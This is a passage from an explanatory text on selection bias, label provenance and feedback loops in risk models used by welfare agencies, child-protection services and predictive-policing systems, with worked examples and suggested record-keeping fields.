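De-Arteaga and colleagues tried using officials' agreement instead. They studied 83,311 referrals to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and those are the only calls for which the county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home. The researchers trained one model to predict the staff's decision, which is recorded for every call, and another, trained on the investigated calls, to predict placement. The placement model gave fairly low scores to calls that staff would almost certainly dismiss, so its predictions broadly matched the staff's decisions on those calls. In a partly simulated version of the data, the two models' predictions for such calls differed widely, and a test on the investigated calls alone did not reveal the difference.

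Their remedy was to add calls with less than a 5 percent chance of investigation to the training data as cases without a placement. This assumes that staff who consistently dismiss a kind of call are right to do so, which may be reasonable for experienced hotline workers, but an enforcement agency should be wary of it. If auditors have never looked at a certain kind of business, the reason could be expertise, lack of staff or a shared blind spot, and in each case the remedy would label those businesses as compliant. De-Arteaga and colleagues left shared bias to future work.

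### The Rotterdam welfare model

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to reinvestigate. The most detailed account comes from Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that obtained the model file and source code. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but it accidentally included the actual rows, without names, in the code behind the charts.

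The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which took 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, time spent in a relationship and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. The model was a gradient boosting machine, a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree is built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Rotterdam's had 500 trees, each containing up to nine questions about a person, and their combined answers gave a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation, though it did not necessarily investigate the same person two years running. In practice, it investigated about 1,000 to 1,500 people a year. Some had to send in bank statements, while investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

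The risk model's target was whether an earlier investigation had found a violation, deliberate or not. Cases had come to be investigated through several routes, or selection channels. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had used random draws, themed campaigns and the risk model itself, and that results from all three went into the training data. A themed campaign might cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse also lists anonymous tips as a channel.

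About 50 percent of the people in the training data had a violation on file, compared with about 21 percent of the people the city investigated at random. By the formula above, these figures imply an average selection ratio of about 3.8, close to that of group A in version (c). The gap proves that the training cases were not a random sample, but it does not by itself prove that the ranking was wrong, because a ratio of 3.8 for everyone would not change the order. However, different channels probably reached different people. For example, Lighthouse notes that women might be reported through tips more often than men. If tips uncovered more violations than campaigns did, the model would learn to associate women with violations even if both sexes broke the rules equally often.

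The dataset included only 52 welfare recipients under 27. That age group made up 6.93 percent of the city's welfare population, so a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Even if the 52 had been drawn at random, chance could shift a recorded violation rate of 50 percent by about 14 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 3 points for 880 people. Age was nevertheless the model's most important input, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and younger people received higher scores. Changing only age could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559.

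The city's official entry in the Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, states instead that the model did not process information such as nationality, age or health status. Lighthouse's account of age is more reliable because Lighthouse had the model and Rotterdam's list of how much each variable counted.

#### Changing one attribute at a time

To test how particular traits affected the model's scores, Lighthouse ran what was in effect a paired-file test, scoring the same case twice with one attribute changed. For gender, the journalists made two copies of the whole training dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and a woman in the other, and compared how many people scored above the high-risk threshold. Because some variables depend on each other, the team had to follow more than 130 rules when changing the data, such as not listing two children for someone recorded as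 having none.

| What the journalists compared | Effect on being flagged |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch with good Dutch, across all the variables that measure it | About 2.2 times as likely |
| Language requirement not passed with passed 720 days ago | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Women with men | 1.25 times as likely |
| Parents of one child with the average | 1.09 times as likely |
| Mothers in financial difficulty with men who have the opposite traits | Almost 3 times as likely |
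| Migrant mothers with single Dutch men | More than 5 times as likely |

The journalists also compared the real groups in the data without changing anything, and the two methods sometimes gave very different answers. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common above the threshold as in the data as a whole, but changing every record to show a parent of one child raised the share flagged by a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from things that go along with having children, such as a past relationship. Women's average score, by contrast, was 0.01 higher than men's in the real data and almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so other information in women's files partly offset the effect of gender.

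These results show how the model used each attribute, but not whether it was wrong to do so. If people with poor Dutch did make more reporting errors, perhaps because the forms are in Dutch, an accurate model would also score them higher. Lighthouse could not settle this because its data did not include outcomes or identify the people the city had selected at random. It therefore could not calculate false positive rates for men, women or any other group. Some of the altered profiles also described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child. A second run on artificial data mostly gave similar results.

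Rotterdam's own tests could not settle the matter either. The city's internal documents described the model as 50 percent better than random selection, but Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". The city tested the model on a held-out part of its past investigations, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021), a set of government answers to the Dutch parliament. Those cases had come through the same channels as the training cases, so they shared any distortion.

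#### How the city responded

At first the city defended the system. According to the Pulitzer Center, alderman Richard Moti told a Dutch broadcaster that neither the algorithm's data nor its results were biased, and Accenture promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in a paper. An internal audit had found that the developers had thought carefully about avoiding bias. But *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that nobody could trace how the developers had made their ethical choices. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations.

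Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after changing its variables four times. The city later told Lighthouse that it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, that language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, and that no model of this kind could be entirely free of bias. It also noted that some residents born in the Netherlands have low literacy. The source code contained a script to check whether groups such as women were over-represented among high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. According to the Algorithm Register, the city formally stopped using the model in early 2022 and gave up on an improved version because it could not rule out that the inputs revealed people's origin.

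### The Dutch childcare benefits model

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the national benefits office stopped parents' childcare payments and demanded large sums back, often over small errors or missing documents. The office chose whom to examine partly by using a self-learning risk model. It is unclear how much of the harm the model caused, but official letters to parliament describe how it learned.

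Staff built the model in 2013 for rent and childcare benefits, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). They trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. At first, most of these came from earlier manual reviews. Later, staff added applications the model had selected and some drawn at random. From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored applications every month, and those it scored as riskiest went to staff, who saw neither the score nor the reason for the review. The number sent depended on how many cases staff could handle.

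One input recorded whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The office included it partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had noticed more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The ministry says this effect shrank over the years as the model was trained on more correct applications from non-Dutch people, and the office dropped the input from the childcare model in October 2018. The effect may have shrunk because the early examples had overstated the difference, or because non-Dutch applicants had begun to make fewer errors. The ministry mentions better guidance in other languages, which would fit the second explanation. Random cases from each year could separate the two explanations, but the letter gives no results for them.

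The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and this use was one of the grounds for fines totalling €2.75 million. The model still had information related to nationality after the field was removed. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledges that another input, the age of a person's citizen number, is linked to nationality because it shows how long someone has been in the country. The same letter reports that about 79,000 people were manually reviewed after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them.

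Officials then asked whether these people had also been treated more harshly after selection. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reviewed 1,200 case files that the model had selected and 1,200 that had come through other channels, and found no sign of harsher treatment. This suggests that the model mainly affected who was checked, and had less effect on what officials recorded during a check. The evidence is weaker for rent benefits because the comparison group was unsuitable. Applicants in that group had recently been through another check, and staff asked only 12 of 600 for information.

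The files also show that the outcomes, which the model later learned from, could be unreliable. Staff had asked for information in 448 of the 600 childcare cases the model selected, and received no full answer in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221 cases, and in 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The office lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of all applications the model selected, but the ministry concedes that some corrections were wrong because documents had not arrived or staff had not filed them properly.

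About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected are also recognised victims of the wider affair. The study did not assess whether the model had been right to select anyone, because the ministry had already concluded that it could not reconstruct the selection.

### Reconstructing selection channels from case files

An agency that still has its case files can often do better, especially if it starts before building a model. The steps below combine the Dutch file review with the methods described above.

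1. **List the channels for each year.** Work instructions, campaign plans and interviews with long-serving staff show which channels existed and when. The Dutch ministry found more than seventy documents about its model but could not promise that the list was complete, because many had never reached a central archive.

2. **Look for traces of the channel in each file.** A tip may survive as a letter or a phone note. A themed campaign often appears as many cases opened in the same week in one district, and an automatic selection as a batch entry like those in Kristen Mendyk's Michigan file. Give every case a channel code, and allow "unknown" as a code so that nobody has to guess.

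3. **Have people read a sample.** Draw files from every channel and year, because instructions change over time. The Dutch study used reviewers who knew the benefit rules but had never handled cases from the model, and asked them to note what happened without judging it. Two people should code some of the same files independently. If they often disagree about the channel, the codes are not good enough to use.

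4. **Count cases by channel and group, and compare them with the whole population.** This is how Rotterdam's 52 young people would have come to light. The table should also give the violation rate for each channel, and show separately how many violations rest on evidence and how many on an unanswered letter.

5. **Train a model to predict who was checked.** It needs data on everyone the agency could have checked, including people it never looked at. Groups with a predicted chance near zero are those about which the records say almost nothing, and the agency should not score them until it has checked some of them at random.

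6. **Compare random checks with the rest, group by group.** If tips find violations in 50 percent of cases in one group and random checks find 20 percent, the selection ratio for tips is 4. The important question is whether it is also about 4 in other groups. Where there are too few random checks to tell, the agency needs to carry out more.

7. **Test how much the unknown cases matter.** Train the model with and without them and compare the people it selects. If the lists differ a great deal, the result depends on cases whose origin nobody can explain. The channel codes, and the share of cases left as unknown, then belong in the provenance record, the document that states how each part of a dataset came about.

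## Foreseeing what happens when the model's output becomes new data

Rotterdam's model was trained partly on cases that had been selected using its own scores. This created a feedback loop, in which officials use a model's output to direct their checks and the results become the model's next training data. Researchers have studied such loops mostly in predictive policing, where software forecasts crime from past records and police use the forecasts to plan patrols or visits.

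Some of this software ranks people. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, in late 2013. The commander warned him not to commit further crimes, because he was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list".

Most of the research concerns software that ranks places. The best-known product is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011, according to The Markup (2021). It divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and tells officers which ones to patrol on each shift. It predicts the crime rate in a box at time t as

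λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ is the box's background rate and the t_i are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. θ sets how strongly each crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The formula comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Seismographs pick up an earthquake whether or not anyone expected it, but many crimes enter police data only if an officer is nearby.

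### Drug records in Oakland

Police data could not show where drug crime actually happened in Oakland, California, so Lum and Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each grid square to compare with PredPol's forecasts. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. The researchers then ran the published PredPol algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the records. If police had followed it, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents,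 although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

These forecasts show an inherited priority but not a feedback loop, because the patrols added nothing to the data. To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra records to the data. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted squares. Because the 20 percent was assumed, the simulation shows how PredPol would react to extra discoveries but does not estimate how many a real patrol would make.

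Lum answered critics of the study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Some pointed out that people do not always use drugs at home, where the study's estimate placed them. She replied that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not sale. Others objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum said she and Isaac had chosen drugs because independent surveys exist for comparison, and that their argument applied to any unadjusted police records. Her reply to this second objection seems inadequate, since police discover most drug offences themselves but learn of most burglaries from victims.

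### Two districts and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to two districts, A and B, and one officer. An urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day goes as follows.

1. The force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back.
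2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A, or λ_B in district B.
3. If the officer finds one, the force adds another ball of that colour.

Patrols therefore follow recorded crime, and only patrolled crime gets recorded. If A has a share x of the balls, the day adds an A record with probability xλ_A and a B record with probability (1 − x)λ_B. The share of new records that come from A is

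xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

When the true rates are equal, they cancel and leave x. New records arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, and nothing pulls the split back towards half. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If the force starts with six records for A and two for B, A's long-run share averages 75 percent, and B has only a 1 in 16 chance of ending up with most of the patrols. If it starts with 60 and 20, the share stays closer to 75 percent, so a false difference lasts longer when the archive is bigger.

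When the rates differ, each new batch of records has a slightly larger share from the higher-crime district than the existing records do. If officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, B should get about 52 percent of patrols, but in the long run it gets all of them.

The drift can be very slow, though. Starting from 100 records in each district, this urn would typically need about 14,000 records before B's share reached 60 percent, which would take one officer more than 300 years. Real systems can drift much faster because they discard old data. If a force bases each month's patrols only on the previous month's records, the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth every month.

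### Weighting each discovery

The remedy is to weight each discovery by 1 divided by the probability of a patrol in that district. The expected weight of A's daily records is then x × λ_A × 1/x = λ_A, and B's is λ_B, so the patrol shares cancel. This is the same correction as weighting each checked case by 1 divided by its probability of being checked, given its features. Ensign and colleagues use a version that deletes records at random. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the force deletes 90 percent of A's discoveries and 10 percent of B's.

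Suppose a force makes 10,000 patrols a month and starts by sending 7,500 to A and 2,500 to B. Officers find 10 crimes per 100 patrols in A and 11 in B, so they record 750 crimes in A and 275 in B. Without weights, B gets 26.8 percent of the next month's patrols. Weighting divides each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 750 / 0.75 = 1,000 for A and 275 / 0.25 = 1,100 for B, so B gets the correct 52.4 percent. The table leaves out chance variation.

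| Months passed | B's share, equal rates, no weights | B's share, 10% and 11%, no weights | B's share, 10% and 11%, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 26.8% | 52.4% |
| 12 | 25.0% | 51.1% | 52.4% |
| 24 | 25.0% | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| 36 | 25.0% | 91.2% | 52.4% |

After a year, the unweighted system with unequal rates looks almost perfect. Anyone who evaluated it then would probably approve it, but two years later B would have nine-tenths of the patrols.

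Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on the Oakland data, using the two areas with the most drug records. The first had 609 records and an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day, and the second had 379 records and an estimated 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. The ordinary urn eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. When the team simulated a year of PredPol 300 times, its forecasts varied wildly between runs. Filtering the records first made the forecasts fluctuate around the correct ratio, though they were still very noisy.

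The weights work only if a patrol finds the same fraction of crime in each district. If officers in district A write up minor offences that officers in district B ignore, the weighted data keeps that difference. In a district with 1 percent of patrols, each discovery counts as 100, so a single arrest can change the forecast sharply.

### When the public supplies the records

Most reported crimes come to the police from victims or witnesses, not patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes around 80 percent of reported crimes to victims or witnesses and about 6 percent to police on the scene. PredPol has said it uses neither arrests nor drug offences.

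Public reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be, which weakens the loop. In the urn, let discoveries have weight w_d and reports weight w_r, with the two adding up to 1. If residents report crime at its true rate, A's share settles where

x = λ_A(w_d x + w_r) / [λ_A(w_d x + w_r) + λ_B(w_d(1 − x) + w_r)]

If the rates are 10 percent in A and 30 percent in B, A should get 25 percent of patrols. It gets about 5 percent if discoveries have a weight of 0.9, 18 percent if the weights are equal, and 24 percent if discoveries have a weight of 0.1. In the last case, officers' own discoveries make up about 7 percent of the records. The loop should therefore be weak for burglary and car theft, and much stronger for offences that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession.

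But residents do not report crime equally everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how this affects a PredPol-like model in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 people to find the share of residents in each of 19 districts who had been victims of crime and the share of victims who had told the police. They then simulated six years of crime to match these figures, deleted the unreported crimes, and had the model choose 50 one-kilometre squares a day as hot spots.

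| District | Residents who were victims in half a year | Victims who reported | Predicted hot spots as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 20.4% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 126.1% |

Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city, but it lost four-fifths of its hot spots because its residents rarely called the police. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, a square needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it. Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model often flagged the wrong squares within a district.

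The simulation contains no patrols, so the bias comes from reporting rather than a feedback loop. Its direction is hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite US research that found no consistent link between neighbourhood disadvantage and lower reporting, and that found the highest reporting rate for assaults between Black people. An agency therefore can't assume that victim reports will either remove the bias in arrest data or repeat it.

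### Evidence from real patrols

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and they did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days.

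Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as common on algorithm days. The algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5 percent compared with 14.9 percent under the analysts' maps. So the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues, who include founders of PredPol, acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both and had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

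The trial could not have revealed a loop either. The same divisions switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, so any records that one kind of patrol added were available to the other the next morning. The algorithm also used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and the urn model suggests that a loop would be weak for such reports.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined PredPol in ordinary use, drawing on more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 US police agencies between 2018 and 2021. The data came from an unsecured server. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas that PredPol targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in four jurisdictions and Latino residents in seven. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the neighbourhoods PredPol targeted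 had three times the city's average Latino population.

These comparisons use where people live rather than where crime happens, so they show who would see more police but not whether PredPol overstated crime in those places. There is even less evidence of a feedback loop. At the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, or their patrols may have led to few arrests. Only one department provided more than a few days of data on how officers responded, and those data were too sparse to trust.

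The same newsroom later tested accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey. In 2023 it reported that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 had matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a percent. A burglary is unlikely in any one box on a given shift, so a forecast could beat chance and still almost always be wrong. But the low success rate is what matters for an officer deciding how to treat someone standing in the box.

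### Loops without a biased history

Feedback loops can develop even when a police force starts with clean data. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares and ran PredPol's algorithm on them. About 30 percent of crimes were recorded without extra policing, and a larger share were recorded where the forecast was high. Within ten simulated days the algorithm was favouring some squares, and by day 48 the map had split into heavily policed and neglected areas, although crimes still occurred at random.

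The researchers blame the choice of model, because PredPol assumes that one crime makes another nearby more likely and so treats chance clusters as signs of more crime to come. Yet when they ran it without records from patrols, it correctly treated the crimes as random. The split also did not appear when patrols added little to what the police would have recorded anyway. This kind of loop apparently needs both an algorithm that reacts to chance clusters and patrols that add records in the places it sends them.

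Older methods can produce feedback loops too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol in Baltimore with hot-spot mapping, which looks for places where past crimes were dense. The study simulated 300 days from January 2019 in eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported any. One officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, and two together had a 75 percent chance.

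PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police numbers in five. But its patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings, compared with six for hot-spot maps based on the past month and three for maps based on a longer history. A short pilot could therefore favour the system whose patrols become unequal fastest.

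The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes. In some settings the racial gap narrowed for a while because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, much as the unweighted system in the table passes through the correct split after a year. Semsar and colleagues assumed that the city's records included all crime and that patrols deter nobody, so their results are more reliable as a description of the algorithms than of Baltimore.

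Officers can also create a loop without any software. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025, preliminary draft) reports a test of 182 Colombian police captains. The captains saw the number of crime reports from each of two invented neighbourhoods and could look up the share of crimes that residents reported. If one neighbourhood has 120 reports at a 75 percent reporting rate and the other has 100 at 50 percent, the second has more crime, 200 offences to 160. The captains chose correctly 77 percent of the time when the reporting rates did not change the answer, and 41 percent of the time when they did.

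In one version, predicting more crime in a city raised its reporting rate in the next round, and 37 percent of the captains got stuck overpredicting crime in the same place. Software that corrected for reporting rates did not help on average, because the captains who most needed the correction overrode it. An agency that weights its data properly may still have to persuade its staff to believe the result.

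### Whether to act on an accurate forecast

Defenders of predictive policing argue that crime clusters in small areas and that a visible patrol can prevent it without an arrest. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, say that concentrating police in stable hot spots has reduced crime. Their own trials, in Los Angeles and Kent, England, tested forecasts of hot spots that move from day to day. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, reports the Los Angeles result as a statistically significant 7.4 percent drop in crime compared with analysts' maps. Brantingham and colleagues, describing the same trial, give drops of 7.4 percent with the algorithm and 3.5 percent with the analysts, but say the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

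Akpinar and colleagues cite mixed results from trials elsewhere. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime. In one in Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in long-standing ones, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Patrols like these would add almost nothing to arrest data, and if they deter crime, reports from the area should fall and the next forecasts should direct officers elsewhere. Whether a feedback loop develops therefore depends a great deal on what officers do when they arrive.

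An earlier study by one of PredPol's founders found that the software would have directed two to four times as much patrolling at Latino residents of Indianapolis as at white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. People in high-crime areas are also more often victims, and PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would take protection away from the neighbourhoods that suffered most from crime.

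Philosophers disagree about whether an accurate forecast is fair when injustice helped produce the pattern behind it. Deborah Hellman argues that acting on such evidence can compound the original wrong. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, reply that her argument would also rule out evenly spread cameras that direct police to crimes in progress, since poverty and segregation affect where those crimes happen. They think most people find the cameras less unfair than the forecasts.

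One test of evidence is whether it would still point to crime in a similar society without injustices such as segregation and disinvestment. Camera footage passes, but records of which neighbourhoods had crime often fail if those injustices caused the clustering. A record of pickpocketing at a busy station passes because crowds would attract thieves in a just society too. Evidence that fails the test calls for more caution about punitive responses, such as extra stops, and gives an additional reason to provide support, such as street lighting or mediation.

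The test is difficult to apply because nobody can observe the just society. Loi and colleagues answer that reasonable confidence in a causal explanation is enough. That confidence may be possible for a station, but it is harder to reach for an ordinary street with forty years of burglaries. The test also does not settle whether a patrol is a burden or a service. Loi and colleagues accept that officers who act as helpful neighbours may count as support, so the same forecast could be acceptable in one police force and objectionable in another.

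### What the law allows

In the United States, limits on predictive policing have come mainly from cities and police departments. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that 38 percent of departments surveyed in 2014 were already using predictive policing and that Oakland's police turned it down. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing that year, and Oakland followed in 2021. PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, a company that sold its own patrol-planning software, took over parts of the business.

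Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict a person's risk of committing a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. It also generally doesn't cover software that ranks places, because such software doesn't assess a person. PredPol's maps would probably be lawful under Article 5, but a list like Chicago's comes much closer to what it forbids.

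Kent's police have also dropped PredPol, but the British government is planning a larger system. In August 2025 it announced an AI-assisted map, due by 2030, to forecast where crime will happen in England and Wales.

Older discrimination law covers some systems that the AI Act does not. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) that the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, prohibits neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally. An authority can defend such a practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. The rule is weak because someone must first show the disproportionate effect, and people who live under extra patrols rarely have access to the forecasts that led to them.

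### Signs of a loop in operation

To look for the following signs of a loop, an agency needs a log of where its staff went and a field showing whether an official or a member of the public started each record.

- **Finds rise only as fast as checks.** In the first month of the example above, A had almost three times as many recorded crimes as B, but officers found slightly fewer per patrol there. If a district's total grows while its finds per patrol stay flat or fall, the extra records probably come from the extra patrols.
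- **Officials' discoveries rise and other measures do not.** Victim surveys, hospital admissions and calls from the public can all serve for comparison, although each has gaps of its own.
- **The forecasts narrow.** The same few places take a growing share of the list at each retraining. Crime may really have become more concentrated, so the agency should also train a version on public reports alone and see whether it narrows too.
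- **The starting data determines the result.** Two copies of the model, trained on records from different years and then run forward in simulation, should end with similar maps. If each keeps favouring the places it started with, the new data is not correcting the old.
- **Records follow staffing.** When a unit moves away for reasons unrelated to crime, its old district suddenly looks safer in the data, while residents call as often as before.
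- **An area stops resembling its peers.** *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's mix of recorded crime with that of similar areas. A mismatch does not prove that crime is missing or invented, but it tells an auditor where to look.
- **The model supplies its own examples.** In a tax or benefits office, the equivalent of the patrol log is the selection channel on each case. If the share of training cases that an earlier score selected grows every year, a loop has the conditions it needs, and a supply of random checks is the surest way to find out whether one has formed.

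## Writing down where the records came from

A few years after an official opens a case, the reason for opening it may be recorded only in an old work instruction or remembered only by a colleague who has retired. The Dutch finance ministry, for example, could no longer reconstruct how its benefits model had selected people.

A provenance record preserves this information while it is still easy to collect. Part of the record is extra columns in the data, which staff fill in for every case. The rest describes the dataset as a whole and the rules in force when the agency built it.

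### What the record should hold

| Field | Where it belongs | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Selection channel | Every row | Tip, campaign, earlier score, random draw or unknown |
| Random checks | Every row, with yearly totals | Each person's chance of selection, and any draws that staff never finished |
| Rules and campaigns | Dated log | What changed, when it began and ended, and who ordered it |
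| Decision on the label | Every row | The official or program that decided, and the evidence |
| Appeal | Every row | Result and date, next to the original decision |
| Missing groups | Description of the dataset | Groups with few or no checks compared with the population, and the reason |
| Earlier models | Every row, with a log of versions | Score, model version and threshold, and whether the official saw the score |

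A case can have more than one selection channel. A tip may arrive about someone a model has already scored highly, so the row should list every channel that applied and mark the one that triggered the check. Staff should record the channels before they know the result, because an official who has just uncovered a fraud may remember a routine review as one prompted by a hunch.

Records of random checks need to show each person's chance of selection as well as the label "random", because a random draw does not always give everyone the same chance. Suppose 10,000 claimants are self-employed and 90,000 are not, and an agency draws 500 people from each group. It finds violations among 30 percent of the self-employed and 10 percent of the others. The rate across the 1,000 checks is 20 percent, but the rate for all claimants is about 12 percent. To correct the figure, an analyst needs to know that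 the chance of selection was 1 in 20 for the self-employed and 1 in 180 for everyone else. The records also need to show which selected cases were left unfinished, because if busy staff put the hardest cases aside, the finished ones are no longer a random sample.

The log of rules lets an analyst find the rows that a bad rule produced. An analyst who had the dates of Michigan's rule on unanswered questionnaires and a code for the evidence in each case could pick out every fraud finding based on a failure to reply. The records also need separate columns for the person who opened the case and the person or program that decided it. In Kristen Mendyk's case, a single "officer" column would have attributed the software's conclusion to the staff member who opened the case.

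Appeals come late, and a model trained before Michigan finished its review in 2017 would have learned from thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. The record should keep the original decision beside the new one, because the reversals show where the agency tends to go wrong. But a finding that nobody appealed may still be wrong. Someone who never received the letter will not contest it, so appeals have a selective-labels problem of their own.

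Adding records about a group missing from the training data can widen the gap between groups if those records are biased. Ceccon and colleagues changed a fifth of a disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. In six of eight tests, the gap was then smaller when they left the whole group out of the training data than when they included it, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. They recommend saving scarce, reliable records about such a group for testing.

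Earlier models can shape a dataset without appearing in it. If software sorts incoming tips before a caseworker reads them, the file will list the channel as "tip" and won't show that software was involved. The same will happen when AI agents start opening cases, unless agencies log what the agents do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from the source data through each recommendation, decision and action to the resulting new data, with a minimum set of fields at every stage.

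### Three channels in one file

An invented file of 10,000 closed checks shows how much depends on the channel column.

| Channel | Checks | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Earlier score | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Random draws | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Whole file | 10,000 | 4,350 | 43.5% |

If everyone had the same chance in the random draws, about 15 percent of the population has a violation. Violations are almost three times as common in the file, so a model trained on the whole file gives scores that are too high. Rescaling the odds corrects for this:

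corrected odds = odds from the score × (0.15 / 0.85) / (0.435 / 0.565) = odds from the score × 0.229

A score of 0.50 means odds of 1. The corrected odds are 0.229, which gives a probability of 0.229 / 1.229, or about 0.19. An official who believed the original score would expect violations in half the cases with that score but would find them in about a fifth. The original score would have to be 0.81 for a violation to be as likely as not.

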